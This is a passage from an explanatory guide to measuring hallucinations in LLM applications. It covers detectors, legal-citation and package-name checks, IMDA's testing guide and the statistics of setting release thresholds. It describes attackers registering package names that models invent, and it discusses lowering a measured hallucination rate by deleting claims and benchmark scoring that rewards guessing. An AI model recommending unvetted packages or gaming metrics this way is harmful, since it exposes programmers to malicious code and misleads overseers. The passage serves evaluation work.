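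Human labels have a different weakness, which is that two annotators can agree because both missed the same invented detail. The RAGTruth dataset contains answers to questions, summaries, and descriptions of data, all written by six models from 2023. According to Greyling, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of the responses and 78.8% of the marked passages, and a third person reviewed cases where they differed significantly. These rates don't measure how often both annotators missed an invented detail.

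Yet in RAGTruth++, which the company Blue Guardrails published as *ragtruth-plus-plus*, new annotators marked ten times as many passages as the original annotators did, about two per answer instead of one in every five answers. The new annotators may have been stricter or split long passages into several short ones, but neither seems likely to explain a tenfold rise.

If the first annotators missed that much, many "false alarms" on RAGTruth were correct. The judge's precision was only 48% on RAGTruth, while the single prompt in the RT4CHART tests had a precision of 86% on RAGTruth++. This suggests that precision measured on the original RAGTruth is too low. The two figures don't show by how much, because the models and prompts differed and precision rises anyway when hallucinations are more common.

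### Reading a model's activations

Some detectors look for signs of hallucination in an LLM's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. These detectors usually use a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations of labeled answers. SAPLMA, from 2023, is a probe that uses the activations from one layer at the last token of the answer.

Other methods trace which text the model relied on. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works backwards through the model's calculations to estimate how much each part of the answer depended on each earlier piece of text. The paper reports that hallucinated parts tend to depend more on what the model has just written and less on the retrieved passages. In the refund example, the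 sentence about a free label might depend mostly on the assistant's previous sentence about returns. A small language model then takes each part of the answer, along with the text it depended on, and classifies that part as hallucinated or not.

These methods need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model through an API don't usually provide. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, get around this by having a second, open model read the finished text:

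1. The reader model processes the source text, the question and the answer in a single pass. It doesn't write anything.
2. The program records eighteen kinds of signal, mostly from the reader's activations. The most important is how much attention each part of the reader pays to the source text while it processes the answer.
3. A set of classifiers, trained on labelled answers, combines the signals into a probability of hallucination.

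On RAGTruth, the seven readers had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, did nearly as well as one eighteen times its size and is small enough to run on every answer. One of the eighteen signals is the score of an existing detector from Vectara, so the results don't come from the activations alone.

The method did less well on new data. On LLM-AggreFact, which Singh and colleagues kept out of training, its balanced accuracy was between 67% and 70%, below the 75% of MiniCheck, a small entailment model from 2024. They attribute this to text length, because they had cut every training source to 1,200 characters and the new sources averaged about 3,000.

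ReDeEP, an older method that compares a model's attention to the context with how strongly it draws on knowledge from its training, also worked poorly on long texts. Chen and colleagues ran it with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the reader, and its AUROC was 0.74 on RAGTruth but 0.59 on TRIVIA+. The method stores a number for every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the memory needed. Even with 95 gigabytes of memory, the researchers could not process 14% of the TRIVIA+ answers.

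Hussain and Kantarcioglu are much more pessimistic about using activations to detect hallucinations. They tested 22 methods and report that on RAGTruth every one had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, close to chance, although their results table includes an exception at 0.78 that the text doesn't discuss. On another dataset, HaluBench, two probes reached 0.91, but the control that compares only wording also scored 0.77.

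The gap between 0.57 and 0.84 on the same benchmark probably comes largely from the amount of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 of their 500 RAGTruth answers, while Singh and colleagues trained on 10,563. A probe with tens of thousands of inputs can't learn much from 400 examples, so a team with a few hundred labelled answers will probably get results closer to 0.57.

### Sixteen detectors on seventeen datasets

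Studies like these are hard to compare because each uses its own models, prompts and labels. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran sixteen detectors under the same conditions. Four open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, answered questions from seventeen datasets, including summaries, code, mathematics and calls to software tools. The detectors fall into three groups by how much of the model they need to see. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models on RAGTruth's tasks:

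| What the detector reads | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The model's stated confidence | 0.60–0.68 |
| Text only | SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.61–0.71 |
| Token probabilities | Perplexity | 0.62–0.74 |
| Token probabilities | Semantic entropy | 0.51–0.61 |
| Activations | SAPLMA | 0.70–0.78 |
| Activations | MIND | 0.63–0.84 |
| Activations | CCS | 0.54–0.57 |

The detectors that read activations include the best in the table and one of the worst. The three groups of detectors each averaged about 0.66 across all the tasks for one of the Llama models. Perplexity did about as well as SelfCheckGPT or better, and it doesn't require generating extra answers.

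The task affected scores as much as the choice of detector did. SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.93 on one model's tool calls and 0.57 on another model's news summaries. A product team can't assume that a detector with a good published score will do well on the kind of text its product generates.

GPT-4o-mini produced all the labels in OpenHalDet. None of the sixteen detectors is a GPT-4o-mini judge, so the inflated scores seen on TRIVIA+ shouldn't occur in the same form. But SAPLMA and some of the other detectors are both trained and tested on GPT-4o-mini's labels, so they could score higher by learning its labeling patterns, including its mistakes. OpenHalDet also doesn't include a separate LLM judge, the type of detector that did best on TRIVIA+.

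### Do newer judges agree with people more?

The F1 of 0.694 doesn't reliably predict how well a current judge would do on a current application, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the models that wrote the TRIVIA+ answers are several generations old. Newer judges are probably better, but newer models also make fewer obvious mistakes, so the hallucinations that remain may be harder to find.

Detectors show some signs of improvement. GPT-5.4 did far better in the tests by Valjakka and colleagues, though only with one of the two prompts and on short factual questions. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) presents FaithJudge, Vectara's judge, which draws on a varied pool of human-marked hallucinations. Vectara reports that this substantially improved its evaluations, whereas the judge tested on TRIVIA+ did no better when given three examples. Arize reports that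 several LLMs judging together were right 92% of the time, compared with 85% for its human annotators.

Those figures come from companies that sell evaluation tools, and another such company found much worse results. In *Hallucination Detection Comparison* (2026), Blue Guardrails tested commercial and open detectors on answers to questions about medicines, in which people had marked every unsupported passage. Six of the tools were right on only 53.6% to 62.3% of the answers, while a coin toss would be right on 50%. Blue Guardrails' own tool came first, so the ranking is weak evidence. The low scores are still a good reason for a team to have people label a sample of its own answers before it trusts any detector.

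## Claims that can be looked up: legal citations and software packages

If an answer cites a court case or tells a programmer to install a package (a bundle of ready-made code), a program can check whether the case or package exists by searching for its name in an index, without a hallucination detector. This is the closest hallucination testing comes to an ordinary software test, which compares the output with a known value. But the search checks only existence, and an answer can cite a real case for something the court never decided.

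### Three legal research tools in 2024

When companies began selling AI tools for legal research, they advertised RAG as a solution to invented cases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims with 202 questions. The team, most of them at Stanford University, registered the questions publicly in advance so that they could not later pick the ones that the tools got wrong.

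Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, for example because a court had overturned the rule. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One asked about the idea that a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

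The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI and to two products from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also asked GPT-4, without giving it any documents. People with legal training then graded every answer by hand in two steps:

1. **Correctness.** An answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal. One false statement made the whole answer incorrect.
2. **Groundedness.** A correct answer was grounded if its citations supported its main claims, misgrounded if they didn't, and ungrounded if it had no citations.

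An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was ungrounded or a refusal. When another grader independently labelled 48 of the answers, the final labels matched 85% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
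| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it rarely gave a complete answer. It searches articles by the company's own lawyers instead of the full body of case law. Westlaw's higher rate may be partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

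These rates include some answers that were faithful to their sources. Lexis+ AI answered one trial question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool took the standard from a real case that described *Casey*. Like the refund assistant's 60 days from an old page, the answer was probably faithful but wrong. The Stanford figures are therefore best read as rates of wrong or badly cited answers.

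These results are also dated, since the tests ran between March and May 2024 and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards. Court orders provide some evidence about newer products. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes *Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". A court order can show that a problem still occurs but not how often, so a law firm can't assume that its current tool is as bad as the 2024 versions, or that it is free of their faults.

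### Real, relevant and still good law

A tester has to check three things about every legal citation:

| Check | How to do it | What kind of check it is |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | Search a case database for the name, volume and page | Exact look-up |
| It says what the answer claims | Read the decision and compare | Judgement |
| It is still good authority | Look up how later courts treated it, then read which point they rejected | Look-up, then judgement |

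One of Westlaw's answers passes the first check and fails the second. It said that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has been returned "any part" of the loan money, and it cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. The case is real (572 U.S. 639), but the Court held the opposite. It ruled that the property returned has to be the property the banks lost, which was the money they had lent and not the collateral.

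An entailment check could catch this error if it had the right passage. But court decisions are hard to check this way because they also set out each side's arguments and the rulings of lower courts. Another Westlaw answer said a court had recognised "participants' full intellectual property protection" for things they made in the online game Second Life. A search for the quotation would succeed because the words appear in the decision, but the court was describing what the defendant, the company behind the game, had announced.

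For the third check, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case. Westlaw's citator puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. Checking for the flag is an exact look-up, but somebody still has to decide whether the flag concerns the point the answer relies on.

The lack of a flag doesn't show that the stated rule is still law, either. The case that Lexis+ AI linked to for the *Casey* standard had a positive symbol in the company's citator, because no court had overturned it. In another answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as current law and supported it with *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned *Arturo D.* A program that checks only the linked case would miss both errors, so the tester has to trace the rule back to the case it came from.

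Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case with a red flag. If so, readers had no citation to check for the claims most likely to be wrong. A citation test should therefore also count important claims that have no citation.

Developers can design an application so that its citations almost always pass the first check. In the design Tay describes in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the model writes only an identifier for each source. Ordinary code then confirms that the identifier matches a document the search returned and replaces it with the full reference from the database. The model never writes a title or an author, so it can't invent one. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, also tested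 100 references from academic search tools and found that the tools almost never make up a source. The remaining faults were small errors in the database's own records and real papers cited for claims they don't support.

A promise of "hallucination-free linked citations" can be true in this narrow sense even if one answer in six is wrong.

Existence checks can also be run on a very large scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Non-existent references rose sharply once LLMs came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references in papers from 2025. Nobody could read that many cited papers to check whether they support the text. A failed look-up doesn't prove that a reference was invented, because a real one may contain a typing error or be missing from the index.

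### Looking up a package name

Programmers install packages by name from public registries, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust. A coding assistant may recommend a package that nobody has ever published. The basic test has four steps:

1. Collect the package names from the answer's installation commands and import lines.
2. Remove the modules that come with the programming language.
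3. Look up each remaining name in the registry, or in a saved copy of it.
4. Count the names that are missing.

Skipping the second step inflates the share of names that appear to be invented. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) took the package names recommended by eight models and looked them up in saved copies of the registries. For Python, 32.3% of the names appeared to be invented without the second step, and 24.7% with it. Import lines cause another problem, because the name in the code may differ from the name in the registry. For example, a program that imports `cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`.

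These rates are a poor guide to the assistants most programmers use, because the eight models include very small ones. One with about 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 names it produced. Adding retrieval reduced the overall Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5%, while some methods that change how a model picks its tokens raised it.

The main study of invented package names is *We Have a Package for You!*, which Spracklen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that they gave about 40,000 programming questions to 16 models and collected more than a million package recommendations. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) summarises their findings: invented names were common, and the rate depended on the model, its size and the programming language. A team therefore can't apply a rate measured for Python to an assistant that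 writes Rust.

The wording of the test questions matters too. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes natural hallucinations, in which the model invents a package name unprompted, from induced ones, in which the user asks for code that uses a nonexistent package. As with customers' leading questions, testers should include both kinds in a test set and measure a separate rate for each.

### When an attacker registers the name

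An invented package name is more dangerous than an invented court case because someone can create a package with that name. *PackMonitor* describes how an attacker can collect the names that popular models invent most often and register them. A programmer who follows the assistant's advice then installs the attacker's code. Once the name is registered, it passes a registry look-up because the package exists.

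*Importing Phantoms* deals with this by also checking dates. A name counts as hallucinated if it isn't in the registry or was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The reasoning is that the model can't have learned about a package that didn't exist yet. If the cutoff is unknown, the rule instead uses the date 90 days before the model's release.

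Suppose a model with a cutoff of January 2026 keeps recommending an invented package called `pandas-pro`, and an attacker registers the name in June:

| When the model recommends it | Plain look-up | Look-up with date rule |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, before the registration | Flagged | Flagged |
| July 2026, after the registration | Passes | Flagged |
| December 2026, by a newer model with a September cutoff | Passes | Passes |

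The last row shows that the date rule only delays the problem. By September the attacker's package could have appeared in the new model's training data, and the rule would then treat it like any other package. The rule can also cause false alarms when an assistant searches the web and correctly recommends a new package. It works well for measuring how often a model invents names from memory. To protect programmers in live use, a company needs a list of reviewed packages, because a registry entry shows only that someone claimed the name.

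For code, as for court cases, checking that something exists is only the first step. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, checked separately for invented packages, imports and functions, and found that invented functions outnumbered both other kinds. For instance, the widely used package pandas is real, but it has no function called `read_jsonl`. Software is easier to check than law here, because a program can list exactly which functions an installed package contains. Confirming that a function does what the answer claims still takes a test or a careful reading of its documentation.

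### Fewer invented references, many unsupported claims

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invent references. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the best models' rate of invented references as at or approaching zero.

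Invented citations were among 50 well-known findings about LLMs that the two Stanford researchers retested on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They called a finding "expired" if the trend across models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. Invented citations had expired, along with 21 other findings, while invented package names and hallucinations in niche subjects had only "weakened". Some of the models still made up citations, since "expired" describes the trend across models rather than the result for each one.

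*HalluHard*, published nine months earlier, gives a much worse impression. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and code. A second LLM plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model being tested has to cite a source for each factual claim. For the first three subjects, a judge model searches for the cited source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the reference is right and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated.

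The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%. Without search, the rate was 60.0%. On the research questions, the two kinds of failure were very different in size:

| Model | Wrong or missing reference | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
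| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 29.6% of its claims about research. Only 7.0% of all the claims had a bad reference, so about three quarters of the hallucinated ones cited a real source that didn't support them. In the paper's example, a model cites SimpleQA, a real benchmark, and says its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the SimpleQA paper requires answers that don't change over time.

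The two studies are compatible, mainly because they measure different things. In their retest, Queen and Zou checked whether the cited works exist, and most of *HalluHard*'s failures would pass that check. *HalluHard* also sets harder tasks. Half of its research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and Fan and colleagues found in a separate test that models often decline to answer about a made-up paper but guess about an obscure real one. Outside coding, errors also tended to increase during a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later, because the model's earlier answers are part of its context.

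Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are now several releases old, and newer and larger models generally did better in *HalluHard*, so 30% is probably too high for the best models today. Some of the failures also happened because the models could find research papers but could not open PDF files, which developers can fix.

Unsupported content is harder to measure than missing references. On about 120 claims from ten answers, the verdicts of *HalluHard*'s judge matched human verdicts 97% of the time for references and 88% of the time for content. Some of the measured content failures are therefore probably the judge's mistakes, but far too few to explain a rate of 52%.

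Most of *HalluHard*'s legal questions come from the Stanford study of legal tools. Search helped much less on legal questions than on research papers, reducing Opus 4.5's hallucination rate only from 44.8% to 33.0%. The 33.0% isn't comparable to Westlaw's 33% in 2024, because *HalluHard* counts individual claims and Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers.

### The count of court cases

The best-known count of AI errors in court filings is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, typically fake citations. It also includes some cases in which a party's use of AI was alleged but never confirmed.

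eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives the total as 149 on 9 June 2025 and 690 on 16 December. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill. In 885 of the American cases the person responsible had no lawyer, and 587 involved lawyers. These are not all punishments, since courts sometimes only gave a warning. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction.

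The total more than tripled in ten months, at a time when the newest models had almost stopped inventing references. The likely reasons are that courts decide cases months after a filing, many people use older or free models, more people use AI to write filings, and judges and opponents have learned to check references. The database can't show how much each of these contributed. It also doesn't record how many filings used AI without any problem, so it gives no error rate.

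It also provides little evidence about particular products. For most of the entries involving American lawyers, the AI tool field contains only "Implied" or "Unidentified". Vaquill counted 117 entries that name a tool, of which about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may lead only because so many people use it.

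## Setting a release threshold: Singapore's testing guide and imperfect detectors

A team deciding whether to release an application needs an error rate and a limit to compare it with. Charlotin's database counts court cases but gives no error rate. In January 2026 IMDA published a voluntary guide, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which draws on tests of real products by more than 30 companies. One of the five risks it covers is "hallucination and inaccuracy", which includes any wrong output, not only unsupported claims.

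### What IMDA recommends testing

IMDA divides the hallucination tests into three groups:

- **Domain knowledge.** The tester writes questions with expected answers, including common questions and ones where a mistake would be costly. If no expected answer exists, the tester checks faithfulness to the documents instead.
- **Out-of-domain questions.** A shop's assistant should answer "What is the refund policy for my television?" and decline "Should parents be held responsible for their child's crimes?" Near misses are harder, such as asking a flight-booking assistant to book a hotel.
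- **Retrieval.** The tester compares the retrieved passages with the ones the search should have found, then checks whether the passages support the answer.

For long answers in the first group, IMDA recommends splitting the text into claims and calculating two scores, accuracy and completeness. Accuracy is the share of the answer's claims that are correct. Completeness is the number of correct claims divided by the number of claims in the expected answer. In the guide's example, a full answer about returning headphones makes five claims: a refund is available, the limit is 14 days, the customer pays for shipping, the refund is for the full price, and it takes five to seven business days. An assistant that replied only "You can get a refund" would score 100% for accuracy and 20% for completeness.

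For the second group, the guide describes KnowOrNot, a free tool from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. It generates questions from an application's documents, removes the relevant information one piece at a time, and checks whether the model still answers. This automates the deletion test that the refund shop ran by hand.

IMDA recommends testing retrieval even when the answers look right, because an application can retrieve irrelevant documents and still answer correctly. It suggests focusing first on whether the search finds everything needed, since models are usually good at ignoring irrelevant passages. It can be hard to know which passage the search should have found. A tester who generates a question from one page can treat that page as the right one, but if a second page has the same information, the test may count a search that returns the second page as a miss.

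### Choosing the limit

IMDA sets no universal threshold, because a mistake in a poetry application matters less than one in a medical chatbot. Each organisation chooses its own threshold before testing, so that nobody sets it to fit the results. A team may change the threshold afterwards only with evidence and a documented reason.

Some limits are "hard gates", where even a rare failure is unacceptable. Others are comparative, so the application might have to do at least as well as its own previous version, the underlying model, a competing product or the staff who did the job before. A comparison with staff is fair only if the team gives them the same questions and grades their answers the same way.

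The guide's example of a numerical limit comes from Litmus, a GovTech service that sends government chatbots 1,600 prompts meant to provoke unsafe or embarrassing replies. By default, 95% of the replies must be safe, though even one piece of harmful specialised advice calls for investigation. A 95% threshold would be a poor default for hallucination, because if the refund shop's assistant gives 10,000 answers a month, it would allow 500 hallucinated ones, most of them to customers who asked an ordinary question.

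IMDA also warns that an application with 99% accuracy can still fail dangerously in the remaining 1%. The shop might therefore set two limits: no wrong deadlines or prices in the test set, and hallucinations in no more than 2% of answers overall.

### 317 flags for 50 hallucinated answers

To apply the 2% limit, the shop needs to measure its hallucination rate. The cheapest way is to count the answers a detector flags, but IMDA advises using LLM judges to supplement human experts, not replace them. A worked example shows how far off a judge's count can be.

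Suppose the shop's judge is as good as the plain judge that Chen and colleagues tested on TRIVIA+, with a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.60. They didn't report its specificity, but we can calculate it from those figures because 35% of the answers were hallucinated. In every 100 answers, the judge caught about 29 of the 35 hallucinated ones. For 60% of its flags to be right, it must also have flagged about 19 of the 65 sound answers, so its specificity was about 0.71.

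Now suppose the judge reads 1,000 of the shop's answers, of which 50 are hallucinated:

| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 41 | 276 | 317 |
| **Not flagged** | 9 | 674 | 683 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 41 of the 317 flags (13%) are right. If the shop used the flagged rate as its hallucination rate, it would report 32% when the true rate is 5%. It could also never meet its 2% limit, because this judge would flag about 29% of the answers from an assistant that never hallucinated.

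### Working back to the true rate

The shop can correct the rate if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Flags come from hallucinated answers that the judge catches and sound answers that it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

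For the shop, that is (0.317 + 0.71 − 1) ÷ (0.82 + 0.71 − 1) = 0.027 ÷ 0.53, or about 5%.

The corrected rate is much less certain than it looks. If people had labelled all 1,000 answers without error, the 95% margin around 5% would be about 1.4 percentage points either way. The flagged rate has a margin of about 2.9 points, and dividing by 0.53 nearly doubles it to 5.4, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 10%. A thousand of this judge's verdicts give about as much precision as 60 perfect human labels.

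Even that assumes the shop knows the judge's recall and specificity exactly. The same 317 flags would give a corrected rate of 1.4% if the real specificity were 0.69, and 8.5% if it were 0.73. Judging more answers doesn't reduce this error.

Taking the judge's recall and specificity from a benchmark is risky for the same reason. On RAGTruth, Chen and colleagues' judge had a recall of 0.86 and a specificity of about 0.795. With those figures, the corrected hallucination rate for the shop's 317 flags would be 17%. The judge used the same model and prompt on both benchmarks, but the questions, sources and answers differed, and the shop's will differ from both.

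The shop therefore needs people to label some of its own answers. It could randomly pick 150 of the flagged answers and 150 of the others. Suppose people find 19 hallucinated answers in the first group and 2 in the second:

true rate = 0.317 × 19/150 + 0.683 × 2/150 = 0.040 + 0.009 = 4.9%

This calculation needs no benchmark figures, and its margin is about 2 points. Labelling 300 randomly chosen answers without a judge would give a margin of about 2.5 points, so a judge this weak adds little to the measurement. The judge is more useful for finding examples, because about one in eight flagged answers contains a hallucination, compared with one in twenty answers overall.

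The correction can give an impossible result. If the judge flagged only 280 of the 1,000 answers, the formula would give a hallucination rate of about −2%. The cause may be chance, or the judge's specificity may be higher on the shop's answers than on the benchmark. Either way, the shop shouldn't report the result as zero hallucinations.

### How much a clean test proves

If people check the answers to 300 test questions and find no hallucinations, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance that none of 300 independent answers contains a hallucination is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test rules out only rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. For other test sizes, when no hallucinations are found, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked.

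IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These sizes are enough to reveal common faults, but they can't establish a low rate:

| Independent tests, no failures | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 given in a footnote in the guide. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would have only a 63% chance of seeing even one such failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

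A small test can also reject a good application. If the shop tests 300 questions, it can allow at most one hallucinated answer and still show that the assistant's rate is below 2%. An assistant with a true rate of 1% would fail that test about 80% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the shop could allow 12 hallucinated answers, and the same assistant would fail about 21% of the time. Teams should do this calculation before choosing a test size, or they may spend weeks fixing an assistant that already meets the limit.

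These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Asking 30 questions ten times each doesn't make 300 independent tests. IMDA also encourages testers to include rare and difficult cases, which helps them find faults but means the failure rate on the test set isn't the rate customers will see. The shop could keep two sets, one of difficult questions for the hard gates and one drawn at random from real customer questions for the overall rate.

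### Lower rates from shorter answers

A team under pressure to meet a limit can lower its hallucination rate without making its answers more useful. The simplest way is to remove text. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from August 2026, describes an experiment on 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. The researchers split the answers into 7,926 claims. A second model judged that 3,014 of these probably had no support in the source, and the researchers tried three repairs:

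1. **Deletion** removes the claim.
2. **Replacement** puts a similar sentence from the source in its place, or deletes the claim if none is suitable.
3. **Rewriting** asks a model to correct the claim, and falls back on replacement or deletion if the correction fails a check.

Three judge models then marked each answer as hallucinated or not:

| | Claims kept | Qwen: hallucinated | Llama: hallucinated | Gemma: hallucinated |
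|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No repair** | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| **Deletion** | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| **Replacement** | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| **Rewriting** | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

Deletion had the lowest hallucination rate with every judge, but it also removed the most text, leaving 64.3% of the average answer. Some of the deleted text was correct. One answer contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both, while replacement and rewriting kept the prison term.

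The system also edited answers that may have needed no repair. RAGTruth's annotators had found no hallucination in 176 of the 916 answers, yet the system edited 83.5% of these. When it used deletion, it removed an average of 2.7 claims from each answer it edited. It made so many edits mainly because the model that checked the claims had a precision of only 40%. Some of the edits were probably justified, because RAGTruth's annotators missed many hallucinations, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which.

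The judges are also too unreliable for the percentages to mean much by themselves. Of the 176 answers without a marked hallucination, Qwen passed 25.6%, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. Gemma's rates can't usefully be corrected, because its recall and specificity add up to only about 1.02. The formula would divide by about 0.02, which multiplies any error in the flagged rate by about 50. The order of the repairs is better supported, because all three judges ranked them the same way.

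Nobody measured whether readers preferred the repaired answers. The amount of text kept is also a poor guide to quality. In one case, the system replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence from the source about its confusing menu, and the replacement counted as keeping the claim.

IMDA also points out that a summary that copies its source word for word will always score perfectly on faithfulness and completeness, and suggests measuring length as well. It makes sense for the refund shop to require a minimum completeness score alongside the 2% limit, so that a version of the assistant that replied only "You can get a refund" would fail.

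### Why "I don't know" needs its own count

An assistant can also lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer. Declining is often the right choice, but a score that counts only correct answers penalises it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of scoring is one reason hallucinations persist. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

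They begin with the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never lowers a model's score and sometimes raises it. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

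Their proposal is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The model is told to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the probability that an answer is correct is *c*, the expected score for answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*, so a model gets the best score by answering only when it is confident enough. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't match its own formula.)

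Suppose the refund shop is choosing between two assistants. On 100 questions, the cautious one gets 70 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 20. The bold one always answers and gets 75 right and 25 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious assistant | Bold assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 75 |
| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 |
| 9 | −20 | −150 |

The bold assistant scores higher only if wrong answers carry no penalty. With a penalty of 9, both assistants score below 0, which is what an assistant that never answers would score.

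Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a general benchmark to base the penalty on real harm, because the harm depends on the application and its users. But a single company, such as the shop, can estimate what a wrong refund promise costs and compare that with the cost of passing the customer to staff.

A model may not follow a threshold stated in its prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When given a threshold, it adjusted, but it gave its own confidence only about two thirds as much weight as the threshold. The shop would have to test whether its assistant abstains at the right point.

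A single score hides information, so the shop should report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, both for questions that the documents answer and for questions they don't. It should also recheck some answers marked wrong before counting them as hallucinations. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer can fail an exact comparison because the answer key doesn't list a valid alternative.

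### A model with a 57% hallucination rate and 12% wrong answers

One widely quoted hallucination rate uses only some of the questions. It comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version had 6,000 questions in six areas, including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis reports three numbers for each model:

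- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
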